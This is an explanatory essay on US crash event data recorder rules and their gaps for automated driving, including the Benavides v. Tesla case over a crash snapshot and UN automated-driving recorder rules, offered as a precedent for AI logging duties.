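# US crash event data recorder rules as a precedent for AI logging duties

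## The 2006 rule: a common format for crash recorders

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function in a car, usually built into the air bag control module, that saves technical data from just before and during a crash. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a regulation on these recorders, 49 CFR Part 563. It specifies what data an EDR must store, how accurate the data must be, and how investigators can retrieve it, but it has never required manufacturers to install one. The EU AI Act now requires similar records, called logs, from the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it classes as high-risk. Logs are automatic, time-ordered records of events. Whether the crash recorder rule can guide AI logging duties depends largely on engineering details that are easy to overlook, above all what triggers a recorder to save data.

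### How a recorder saves a crash

General Motors (GM) fitted the first commercial recorders in 1974, 32 years before the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 briefing *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles*. Recorders spread along with air bags because an air bag controller already has to process most of the relevant readings, and keeping some of them takes little more than extra memory.

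While the car is running, a small buffer of temporary memory stores readings from systems such as the brakes and seat belts. New readings continually overwrite old ones, so the buffer holds only the last few seconds of driving.

The recorder stops overwriting its buffer when the car's velocity changes sharply enough. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), the notice that contains both Part 563 and the agency's reasons for it, sets this "trigger threshold" at a change of 8 km/h or more within 150 milliseconds. That is an average of about 1.5 g, more than ordinary tyres can produce, so an emergency stop alone will not reach it. Once the car crosses the threshold, the recorder freezes the buffered pre-crash data, collects crash data for roughly another quarter of a second, and then copies the record into permanent memory. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a later amendment, explains that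 designers assume the crash has cut off the main battery, so one or more capacitors must hold enough energy for the whole transfer.

The recorder deletes any previous record before saving data from a new crash. If the air bags deploy, it also locks the memory against overwriting. If they do not, it saves up to two events, since a car may hit a barrier and then another car within five seconds, but the rule does not require a lock. The recorders that the Congressional Research Service described also erased records without a deployment after 250 ignition cycles, or about 60 days on average.

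### The problem in 2004

Crash recorders were already common when NHTSA proposed a rule. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2004), the agency estimated that 65 to 90 percent of model year 2004 light vehicles had some recording capability. The range was wide because some manufacturers had not given the agency details. Most systems were also proprietary, and only the manufacturer could download and interpret the data.

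Ricardo Martinez, a former head of NHTSA who had become president of Safety Intelligence Systems Corporation, petitioned for a rule in 2001. He argued that crashes were leaving less physical evidence as cars became electronic, since anti-lock brakes, for instance, leave fewer skid marks. Investigators' calculations of crash severity sometimes differed from the vehicle's own measurements by more than 100 percent. Lack of evidence was again a problem in 2003, when a car drove into a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, and killed several people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, could not establish exactly what the driver had done with the controls. Martinez wanted a standard format and compulsory installation, but NHTSA agreed only to the format.

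### What Part 563 required

Section 563.5 defines an EDR as a device or function that records "the vehicle's dynamic, time-series data" just before or during a crash, for retrieval afterwards. Event data "do not include audio and video data", so the rule doesn't cover camera recordings, though it doesn't ban cameras. The term "time-series" also narrows the definition. NHTSA's first draft covered any device that saved any vehicle or occupant data around a crash. Manufacturers pointed out that this would cover nearly every car, since most air bag modules kept a single snapshot for internal use. The draft would therefore have unintentionally turned a rule on voluntary recorders into a mandate.

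Table I of the regulation lists 15 elements that every EDR must record:

| Subject | Required elements | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of impact | Forward change in speed; its maximum; time of the maximum | First 250 to 300 milliseconds of the crash |
| Driving before impact | Speed; accelerator pedal or throttle; brake on or off | Last 5 seconds, twice a second |
| State of protection | Driver's seat belt; air bag warning lamp | 1 second before the crash |
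| Air bags | Time to deploy, driver; time to deploy, front passenger | During the crash |
| The record itself | Ignition cycles at crash; ignition cycles at download; number of events; time between events; whether the file is complete | As applicable |

Table II adds 30 conditional elements. Two concern the later stages of multi-stage air bags, and a car with such air bags and an EDR must record them. The other 28, including steering input and stability control, apply only "if recorded". Manufacturers can choose whether to save these readings, but any they save must be in the standard form. An investigator may therefore have no steering data, even from a car that measures steering input. NHTSA had proposed a stricter rule that would have required cars equipped to measure these things to record them.

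Table III sets the range, accuracy and resolution of each reading. Speed must be accurate to within 1 km/h and change in speed to within 5 percent. The agency had wanted acceleration readings up to 100 g with an error of 1 percent, but DaimlerChrysler, Ford and Toyota replied that such sensors were "laboratory grade", and the agency settled for 50 g and 5 percent in the final rule. The final limits were still demanding for the industry. In two crash tests, the recorder in a 2004 Chevrolet Malibu, one of GM's latest, gave changes in speed at or beyond the permitted error. According to a later NHTSA notice, also titled *Event Data Recorders*, the agency revised some ranges and accuracies in January 2008 to match current sensors and moved the compliance date, which had been September 2010. The rule took full effect in September 2012.

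The data must also survive the crash tests that cars already undergo under the federal standards for frontal and side impact. After the test, the record must be complete and stay readable for ten days. The NTSB and the consumer group Public Citizen had asked for the data to survive fire, immersion and severe crashes, but the rule requires none of these. The test also exempts the throttle and brake readings, two of the three required readings on driving before the impact, because laboratories crash cars with the engine off for safety.

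The rule requires a standard statement in the owner's manual that the car has an EDR, what it records, and that other parties such as the police can read it if they have the equipment and access to the car. Each manufacturer must also ensure, by licence or otherwise, that a tool investigators can use to retrieve the data is commercially available within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. NHTSA had originally proposed that manufacturers publish enough technical detail for outside companies to build their own readers, but it adopted the licensing option that manufacturers preferred. Even so, the retrieval requirement may be the most useful clause in the regulation, because a standard format is not much better than a proprietary one if only the manufacturer can read the data.

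### Why five seconds

The 2004 proposal called for 8 seconds of pre-crash data. GM, Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Toyota replied that the proposed recording times and rates together would require five to ten times the memory of existing recorders and probably a better processor. Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Toyota suggested 5 seconds, and GM about half that. They also argued that the extra recording time had shown no benefit to people who reconstruct crashes.

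NHTSA accepted 5 seconds of pre-crash data, reasoning that a shorter record would reduce both the data written to memory and the load on the microprocessor. That load affected safety because the same chip may have to fire the air bags. The agency did not believe that data quality would fall significantly "for our purposes", but it cited no study of how long drivers take to get into a crash. It did cite research for shortening the recording of the impact itself, which found that 250 milliseconds captured the maximum change in speed 95 percent of the time. The 5-second figure was a compromise over hardware, and NHTSA replaced it with 20 seconds in 2024.

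Cost also shaped the rest of the compromise. NHTSA had estimated that its proposal would cost $0.50 per vehicle, while DaimlerChrysler, Ford and Toyota estimated $50 to $500. The agency estimated that the final rule, which required less, would cost an average of up to $0.17 per vehicle.

### Leaving installation to the manufacturers

Part 563 is an "if equipped" rule, which sets requirements for recorders only where manufacturers choose to fit them. Several commenters thought this was perverse, because a manufacturer could avoid the requirements by removing its recorders. GM asked for a mandate partly for this reason, and Public Citizen also wanted one. DaimlerChrysler and Toyota wanted installation to stay voluntary.

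NHTSA replied that about 64 percent of model year 2005 light vehicles already had some recording capability, and it expected the share to reach about 85 percent by model year 2010. Manufacturers evidently had their own reasons to install it. A mandate would also have required adding a databus, the internal wiring that lets a car's systems share data, to cheap cars that lacked one. Some consumers were uneasy about who would own and use the data, and a gradual approach left time to address that.

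NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2012) reversed the agency's earlier position and proposed to require recorders in most light vehicles. The agency estimated that about 92 percent of light vehicles from model year 2010 already had some form of recorder, but it proposed the requirement because it thought the makers of the other 8 percent would not add them voluntarily. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a full safety standard would also have let the agency seek civil penalties for a missing or faulty recorder.

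NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on the proposal, most of them about privacy, and many from people who wrongly believed that EDRs recorded their location or driving all the time. It withdrew the proposal in February 2019, for reasons it said were unrelated to the comments. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) reported that 99.6 percent of new model year 2017 light vehicles had compliant recorders, so a mandate would have changed little. Jason Levine, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in Insurance Journal (2019) that the need for uniform crash data grows "with every iteration of advanced safety technology". He was right about the need, but the proposal would not have met it, because it did not change the list of data elements.

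The rule mostly followed the spread of recorders. About two-thirds of new cars had some form of recorder in 2005, before the rule existed, and the share reached 92 percent in model year 2010, two years before compliance became compulsory. Manufacturers knew by then that the requirements were coming, so the rule may have helped a little, and at least it did not make them drop recorders, as critics had feared it would. The last few percent are harder to explain because they came after a mandate had been proposed, and nobody can say how many manufacturers would have held out without that proposal. The figures are also not quite comparable, because those for 2005 and 2010 count any recording capability, whereas NHTSA's 99.5 percent for model year 2021 counts recorders that comply with Part 563.

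The common format, however, was a result of the rule. In 2006 no manufacturer used the trigger that NHTSA chose, and only GM and Toyota recorded pre-crash data that an outsider could download with a commercially available tool.

### The Toyota inquiry

In 2010, before any car had to comply with the rule, NHTSA began to obtain data from Toyota recorders while investigating allegations that the company's cars were accelerating against their drivers' wishes. Toyota had already recalled some models for accelerator pedals that stuck or became trapped. The inquiry led to a January 2011 technical report on Toyota's electronic throttle control, and NHTSA later wrote that this study "helped determine the root cause of each crash".

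That is a strong claim, and the agency made it while arguing for longer recordings. A recorder does help answer the basic question in such a case, whether the driver was pressing the accelerator or the brake. But in 2006 most Toyota recorders took only one reading a second, and a driver can switch pedals faster than that. Part 563 doubled the rate but left other limits in place. It requires recorders to show whether the brake was on or off, but not how hard the driver pressed it. NHTSA had first proposed recording how far the throttle had opened, then agreed with manufacturers to record the position of the accelerator pedal instead. If the allegation is that the electronics opened the throttle on their own, the dispute is about the gap between pedal and throttle, and the required data cover only the pedal. Those data also cannot show whether a foot or a floor mat was holding the pedal down.

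According to the Congressional Research Service, crash recorder data contributed directly to GM's decision to recall 2.6 million vehicles over a faulty ignition switch. After a Chevrolet Cobalt crash killed two teenagers in Michigan in 2008, the recorder showed that the switch had slipped out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. GM received an analysis of the crash from the recorder's manufacturer in May 2009 but did not issue the recall until 2014.

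### What the trigger misses

A recorder saves data only when a change in speed is large enough to trigger it. NHTSA first proposed a threshold of 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, far more sensitive than the one it adopted. Hyundai, Kia and the parts maker Delphi warned that potholes and kerbs would trigger recording, and that constant rewriting could wear out the memory before a real crash. The agency doubted this but adopted the higher threshold that GM and others wanted. It refused to limit recording to crashes in which the air bags deployed, because it also wanted data on serious crashes in which they did not.

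Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked about near misses and fires. NHTSA agreed that near misses hold valuable information, but they usually involve no physical event strong enough to trigger a recording. A very low threshold would produce too many files, and continuous recording would make EDRs much more expensive. Fires outside crashes mostly start with fuel leaks, about which an EDR would have little to record. Some collisions also go unrecorded, because a sideways jolt triggers a recording only in cars whose EDRs store sideways changes in speed, which is optional.

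Collisions with pedestrians can also fall below the recording threshold. A 1,500 kg car that strikes a 75 kg person at 50 km/h and carries the body forward loses about 2.4 km/h from the impact. Full braking takes off roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which leaves the total just short of the 8 km/h threshold. Unless an air bag deploys, a recorder that meets Part 563 need not save anything from a collision that may have killed someone. At impact, the buffer holds the car's speed and braking from the last few seconds, but if the car keeps running, new readings soon replace them.

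## From 2015 to 2026: who owns the data and how much is kept

Part 563 standardised crash records but did not specify who could read them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), no federal standard covered the ownership, use or privacy of the data. The Driver Privacy Act filled that gap in December 2015, as a few short sections of U.S. Congress' *Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act* (2015), a large transport funding law. The next section of the law required NHTSA to determine how long a recorder should record, which eventually led the agency to raise the requirement from 5 seconds to 20.

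### The owner's rights and the five exceptions

Section 24302 makes any data that an EDR retains the property of the vehicle's owner or, for a leased vehicle, the lessee. The age of the vehicle doesn't matter. Nobody else may access data "recorded or transmitted" by the EDR, with five exceptions:

- A court, or another judicial or administrative authority with jurisdiction, authorises the retrieval. The data must then meet that authority's usual standards for evidence.
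- The owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Consent can be for any purpose, including repairs. Agreeing to a subscription that describes how data will be retrieved and used also counts.
- Federal investigators from the NTSB or NHTSA retrieve the data for a safety investigation. They may not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number, except that they may give the number to the manufacturer.
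- Someone retrieves the data to find out whether a crash calls for emergency medical help, or to assist with that help.
- Researchers retrieve the data for traffic safety research and disclose neither the owner's identity nor the vehicle identification number.

"Property" here mostly means control over access, and a court can override it. Prosecutors regularly use recorder data against the people who own it. *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*, a 2020 law review note by Harper, describes a Massachusetts driver whose recorder showed 58 mph five seconds before a fatal crash. The driver tried to exclude the evidence but was still convicted of negligent motor vehicle homicide.

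An injured pedestrian or passenger doesn't own the car's data and needs the owner's consent or a court's authorisation to get it for a lawsuit. The same applies to a driver who doesn't own the vehicle. In a Missouri manslaughter case that Harper discusses, the accused was driving his employer's semi-truck. The Act covers motor vehicles generally, not only the light vehicles under Part 563, so any ownership right in that truck's data would have been the employer's.

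Owners may also struggle to read their own data. The leading download kit cost $7,300 when Harper was writing, and using it appeared to require training. Section 24302 sets no penalty for unauthorised access and doesn't require anyone to preserve a record after a crash.

### Police downloads

States began legislating before Congress did, and by November 2019 Harper counted 17 with laws on EDR data. California and New York generally require the owner's consent or a court order for access to the data, with exceptions for safety research and repairs. California's definition of a recording device is broader than the federal one. It includes devices that record where a vehicle has travelled, if the data is meant to be retrieved after an accident, so it might cover some built-in navigation systems.

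These laws matter most when the police want the data. A 2009 survey of Texas police departments found that they downloaded it in 66 percent of fatal or possibly fatal crashes, but in only 2 percent of crashes with minor injuries. Police in California and Missouri routinely downloaded the data without a warrant. Whether that is legal depends first on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, and state courts have disagreed about whether a download is a search.

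Harper found six appellate opinions from five states, four of which treated downloading a recorder's data as a search. A California court held in 2013 that it was not a search, because anyone on a public road can observe a car's speed and brake lights. A Georgia appeals court also found no search, but the state's highest court reversed it in 2019, leaving California as the only one of the five states to hold that a download is not a search.

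In the Florida case, police downloaded a record without a warrant 12 days after a fatal crash. The court suppressed the evidence in 2017, partly because the Driver Privacy Act supported the driver's expectation of privacy. But even when a download counts as a search, police don't always need a warrant. A New York court assumed in 2004 that a roadside download was a search and still allowed it. Police may also search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime.

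Ownership could carry more weight if courts adopted a test that Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed in a 2018 Supreme Court dissent. He would ask whether the thing searched is "yours under law", and under the Act, EDR data belongs to the vehicle's owner. Harper applied the test to recorder downloads and concluded that it would be no more predictable than current doctrine.

### Does the Act cover telemetry?

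The owner's rights under the Act depend on its definition of an EDR, which it borrows from Part 563. That definition was written for crash recorders and doesn't include video. Telemetry, the data a vehicle sends to its manufacturer's servers, often comes from other systems and doesn't depend on a crash. On the most natural reading, the Act doesn't cover telemetry, even when it contains the same speed and brake readings as the EDR.

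The law can arguably be read more widely. The definition covers any "device or function" that records the right kind of data around a crash, wherever it is in the car, and the access rule extends to data that an EDR transmits. A manufacturer that automatically received the EDR's record after a crash would therefore need consent or another exception. But the ownership clause mentions only data that the EDR retains, so it is less clear who would own the manufacturer's copy. The subscription exception may also give the manufacturer all the permission it needs.

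The Senate Commerce Committee evidently wanted the term "event data recorder" (EDR) read narrowly for automated vehicles. It warned against an interpretation that would burden their development, and it expected the EDR to be "discrete" from the devices that operate them. Under that reading, the owner of an automated vehicle would own a few seconds of data in the air bag module but would have no claim under the Act to the driving computer's logs.

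Two bills would extend owners' rights to this other data. Auto Rental News' *New Federal Vehicle Data Privacy Bills Would Empower Fleet Owners, Consumers* (2025) reported their introduction in December 2025. The DRIVER Act, from Representatives Diana Harshbarger and Lori Trahan, would require manufacturers to give owners full access to all data their vehicles generate. The Auto Data Privacy and Autonomy Act, which Representative Eric Burlison and Senator Mike Lee reintroduced, would bar manufacturers from accessing certain data without the owner's consent and limit what they may collect. Car rental companies support both bills, partly because manufacturers charge them for data from their own fleets. Neither bill had gone beyond introduction when the article appeared.

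### The case for 20 seconds

Section 24303 gave NHTSA a year to report on how much recording time investigators need, and two years after the report to issue a rule. The agency delivered the report in September 2018, nearly two years late, and issued the rule in December 2024, more than four years late. Although the section led to longer recording, it refers to the period during which EDRs "may capture and record" data, which sounds more like a limit than a minimum.

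Researchers at Virginia Tech carried out the work, known as the EDR Duration Study. They examined rear-end, intersection and road departure crashes, which make up about 70 percent of passenger vehicle crashes. In the first phase, they used records from real crashes to see how often 5 seconds of data missed the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash. According to NHTSA, the recorders missed the start of steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of road departure crashes. They missed the start of braking less often, for about 35 percent of drivers who braked.

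The steering figures are less reliable than they look. Few of the recorders stored steering data, because it was optional. The researchers also assumed they had missed the start of a manoeuvre whenever the wheel was already turned when the record began, but the driver could simply have been following a bend.

Crash records that stop at 5 seconds can't show how much more time is needed. For the second phase, the researchers therefore turned to two studies that had continuously recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They measured how long the relevant actions lasted:

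| Type of crash | Median duration | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 seconds | 16.0 to 18.6 seconds |
| Road departure | 3.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The ranges for intersections reflect roads of different widths. Across all three types, 20 seconds covers the 90th percentile, but NHTSA acknowledges that intersections heavily influence this figure. Without them, 12.3 seconds would be enough. The intersection figures cover the whole approach and crossing, so they include ordinary driving and the mistake that caused a crash. The agency considers this useful because a longer record can show whether a driver ran a red light or rolled through a stop sign, provided investigators also have information about the intersection.

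The EDR committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, argued that the study measured driver behaviour rather than the causes of crashes, and that the additional seconds would almost always show steady driving. It also objected that the cars in the study lacked modern safety features, and that the researchers had cut 8-second records down to 5 seconds instead of checking what the extra time added. GM had already moved to 8 seconds voluntarily and thought that was more than enough. Ford wanted further studies on newer cars.

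NHTSA replied that drivers' actions are central to why crashes happen, citing research by Asad Khattak and colleagues that found driver error in 93 percent of observed crashes. It had shortened the 8-second records to match the rest of the sample. In the newer cars of the second phase, anti-lock brakes had activated between 2 and 9 seconds before a crash, so even modern systems could act before the old 5-second window began. These replies make a good case for recording more than 5 seconds, but the case for 20 seconds rather than about 12 still depends on intersections.

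The rule also raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second, a less controversial change. At the old rate, the recorder could miss a driver pressing the accelerator to the floor for a quarter of a second. Investigators might then not realize that the driver had hit the wrong pedal.

### Memory and cost

The old rule required 11 readings for each pre-crash element (two a second for 5 seconds, plus the initial reading). The new rule requires 201 (ten a second for 20 seconds, plus the initial reading), which is 190 more. The change applies to three required elements (speed, accelerator and brake) and four that manufacturers may choose to record (engine speed, anti-lock brakes, stability control and steering). A recorder that stores all seven must therefore store 7 × 190 = 1,330 more data points per event.

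NHTSA estimated the extra memory at 1.33 kilobytes per event, assuming one byte per data point, or 2.66 kilobytes for the two events a recorder may have to store. GM estimated that its latest recorder would go from about 720 bytes per event to 8,260, or roughly 25 kilobytes for the three events it stores. The estimates differ largely because GM included all 46 pre-crash elements it records, most of them voluntarily. It wanted to sample them all at the same rate to keep the software simple.

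NHTSA answered that some recorders already record data at several rates, and that a manufacturer short of memory could stop recording elements the rule doesn't require. That would satisfy the rule, but investigators might get a longer record of fewer elements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, warned that some manufacturers might drop optional elements, including the status of driver assistance features.

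The two sides also disagreed about cost. In its 2022 proposal, NHTSA estimated that extra memory would cost $0.003 per vehicle. The Alliance estimated $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing, for a total of $231.36 million in the first year and $88.56 million in each later year. In the final rule, NHTSA accepted that some recorders would need new hardware and raised its estimate to between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle, or $13.26 million to $33.52 million a year.

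The $0.87 is the Alliance's development cost figure spread over ten years of sales, so the remaining dispute was about hardware. NHTSA estimated the hardware cost at up to $1.33 per vehicle, using online component prices with a 70 percent discount for bulk buying. It also misstated the size of the backup capacitors by a factor of about 1,000 because it confused microfarads with millifarads. When NHTSA corrected the error in November 2025, the cost of upgrading the capacitors stayed at $0.02. The agency never quantified the safety benefits because it could not tell how much of any future improvement would be due to better crash data.

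### Privacy and the longer record

SAE argued that recording 20 seconds of data would capture driver actions unrelated to the crash, which would threaten drivers' privacy and mislead investigators who lacked evidence from the scene. The Alliance objected that much of the extra driver behaviour recorded would be of little help in finding the cause. NHTSA responded that EDRs don't record personally identifiable information, that they routinely overwrite their data unless a crash triggers them, and that the Driver Privacy Act restricts access to the data.

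The second point is the strongest, since a longer buffer doesn't create a continuous driving history. The other two are less reassuring. Police who download a record from a particular car usually know who was driving it, and the Act lets a court authorise access. After a crash, the new rule gives prosecutors four times as many seconds of driving to examine. This affects privacy, though better investigations may justify it.

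### The delay to 2031

The 2024 rule was due to apply to new vehicles from September 2027. The Alliance, SAE and Fiat Chrysler's US company petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. They argued that development cycles last several years and that manufacturers had already settled the designs of many upcoming models. NHTSA kept the 20-second requirement but proposed more time, and in May 2026 it adopted a gradual schedule. At least 25 percent of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, 50 percent from September 2029, 75 percent from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. The agency expects the delay to save the industry between $35.54 million and $89.82 million in total.

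Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay. It pointed out that nearly 41,000 people had died on US roads in 2023, that almost all new cars already had recorders, and that the final date would be more than a decade after Congress's deadline. It also argued, as NHTSA itself had in 2022, that the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little memory. A vehicle technology group within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers called the delay a "failure of regulatory duty". It wanted to keep the 2027 date and add an encrypted lock to stop outsiders from reading or deleting crash data through a car's diagnostic port. NHTSA declined to add the lock because it was outside the proposal's scope. Petitions against the new schedule were due by 2 July 2026.

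Apart from cost, NHTSA's main reason for the delay was that manufacturers might switch their recorders off rather than redesign them in time. That would have been legal under an "if equipped" rule, which covers only vehicles that have a recorder. In 2024 NHTSA had considered the same warning and written that it "does not share that concern". By 2026 it treated the risk as serious, although it still had no figures on how many manufacturers would switch their recorders off.

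## Automated driving crashes and the data the rule leaves out

NHTSA's 2024 rule will extend recordings to cover the 20 seconds before a crash, but most of the data will still describe a human driver. Two of the three readings that Part 563 requires for this period come from the pedals. The regulation defines the throttle reading as the acceleration the driver requested and the brake reading as whether the driver pressed the pedal. If software applies the brakes, the recorder may correctly show the pedal as "off" while the car is stopping hard. The third reading is speed, which can't identify what slowed the car.

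Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA had proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. The agency is also rewriting other standards that assume a human driver. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) lists the rules on lamps, windscreen wipers, brakes and rear visibility among them, but not Part 563.

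### What investigators need when software drives

Driver assistance features steer, brake or accelerate while a human is responsible for supervising them. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under defined conditions. After a crash, an investigator has to find out whether either was active, and whether the human had overridden it or was still taking over.

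The next problem is finding which part of the software failed. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) divided an ADS into perception, path planning and control. Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian without slowing down. Its sensors may have missed the person, or the software may have detected something and classified it as a signpost. The software may also have recognised a pedestrian but planned a path that was too close, or it may have ordered the car to brake and the brakes failed. The crash recorder could show the same steady speed until impact in all four cases.

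| What the investigator needs to know | Data that would show it | What Part 563 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was in control | Times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or was overridden | Nothing |
| What the sensors detected | Camera, radar or lidar data, with the position of each object | Nothing |
| How the software classified it | The label given to each object, and any changes | Nothing |
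| What the software planned | Intended path and speed | Nothing |
| What the car did | Commands to the steering, brakes and motor, and the response | Speed, accelerator pedal, brake pedal on or off |
| Which software was running | Version number | Nothing |

The version number matters because manufacturers can update a car's driving software remotely. Investigators who test an identical model a month after a crash may be testing different software.

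### The requests for automation data

When NHTSA proposed the 20-second rule in 2022, many commenters also asked for new kinds of data. According to NHTSA, the NTSB wrote that fully understanding crashes involving driver assistance would take more pre-crash data than the regulation requires. The Center for Auto Safety wanted records of how sensors had degraded, what objects the system had detected and how it had processed its response. The insurer State Farm thought vehicles should record all available information relevant to a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute, both research bodies funded by insurers, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording, which would capture some of the pedestrian collisions the current threshold misses.

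Several commenters asked for a standard format for data from these systems, and some thought new data elements would do more for safety than longer recording. Bosch, which makes recorders and the tools that read them, recommended separate recorders to show who was in control.

NHTSA agreed in its 2024 rule that more data elements might help investigators, but said they were outside the scope of the rulemaking. Congress had told it to set a recording time, and its proposal had not mentioned new elements. The agency said it might consider them in the future.

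NHTSA's answer was legally reasonable, since an agency can't easily add requirements to a final rule if it didn't propose them first. But NHTSA had written the proposal, and the NTSB's point applied just as much in 2022. Manufacturers still decide what to record about automation. Some 2021 models saved the status of adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking or lane departure warnings. Part 563 doesn't set a format for any of these, so investigators again face some of the problems they had before the rule was issued in 2006.

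### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash involving driver assistance best shows how much this missing data can matter. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controlled the car's speed and steering, but McGee was supposed to supervise it. He dropped his phone and looked away to find it. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

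The Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, traces what happened to the car's data. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, including what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marked the data for deletion. According to court testimony, Teslas do this routinely.

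About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could from the unit behind the central screen and said the data was corrupted. The snapshot was in the other computer, the Autopilot control unit. The technician said he had never switched it on, but Tesla later withdrew his account and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

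The victims' side spent years trying to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it didn't have it. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had long extracted data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The hacker refused because starting it could trigger a software update and destroy the evidence. That October, working from a forensic copy, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019.

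The jury saw an annotated video that the hacker made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The software was planning a path straight through the parked vehicle.

Tesla argued that the video helped its defence because it showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it travels 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes about 160 feet of hard braking on a dry road, so the car might just have stopped in time if it had braked fully when it detected the vehicle. A human who first noticed the danger at 170 feet would have used up most of the 1.9 seconds reacting. Tesla's argument therefore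 depends on how much earlier an attentive driver would have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, which can't be determined from the detection distances.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and awarded $243 million against it, about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee alone, and said after the verdict that his foot had been on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot. An ordinary crash recorder can help check the pedal's position, but the data the rule requires can't show whether Autopilot was on.

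### Who controlled the evidence

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had not tried to hide it. He told the jury that Tesla had believed it did not have the snapshot and then discovered it did. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy, but the company later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

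Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant when it asked her to throw out the verdict. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the jury significantly.

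The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If that limit is calculated from the $43 million in compensatory damages that Tesla owes, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. Overturning the verdict would not solve the problem with the data.

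The snapshot was not an EDR record, so none of the protections in Part 563 applied to it. An EDR must lock its memory after an air bag deployment, but the Tesla marked its snapshot for deletion within moments of the crash. Manufacturers must make sure investigators can buy a tool to read an EDR, but the plaintiffs in this case needed a hacker to get the snapshot data. The Driver Privacy Act would not have helped them much, since it covers only EDR data and they didn't own the car.

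Tesla controlled the only other copy, and the plaintiffs could not check for themselves whether it still existed. They succeeded because the police had kept the damaged computers for five years and nobody had overwritten the chip. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover the same evidence from a similar crash today.

### Recorders for automated driving

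Other rules and standards cover some of this missing data. UN Regulation 160 is an international counterpart to Part 563, but Europe, unlike the US, has made crash recorders compulsory. New types of car and van have needed one since July 2022, and all new cars and vans since July 2024. According to NHTSA, the regulation lists 23 mandatory pre-crash data elements, and a later version added elements for modern safety technologies. The regulation also requires a recording when a car's pedestrian protection system, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates. The minimum recording time is still 5 seconds at two readings a second. European recorders have to save more kinds of data than American ones, which will have to save a few kinds for longer.

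UN Regulation 157 deals directly with the question of who was driving. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car in its lane on certain roads until they ask the driver to take over. Every car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a recorder that logs when the system was in control and when control changed hands. It must log an entry each time:

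- the system switches on or off, including whether the driver used a switch or overrode it with the steering, accelerator or brake;
- the system asks the driver to take over, and why;
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the system begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk because the driver has not taken over;
- the car detects a collision or triggers its EDR;
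- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Each entry in a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) has a date and a time accurate to within a second. Investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running and read the data through a standard interface. Because a DSSAD can record without a crash, it can provide evidence about a near miss or a collision too gentle to trigger an EDR.

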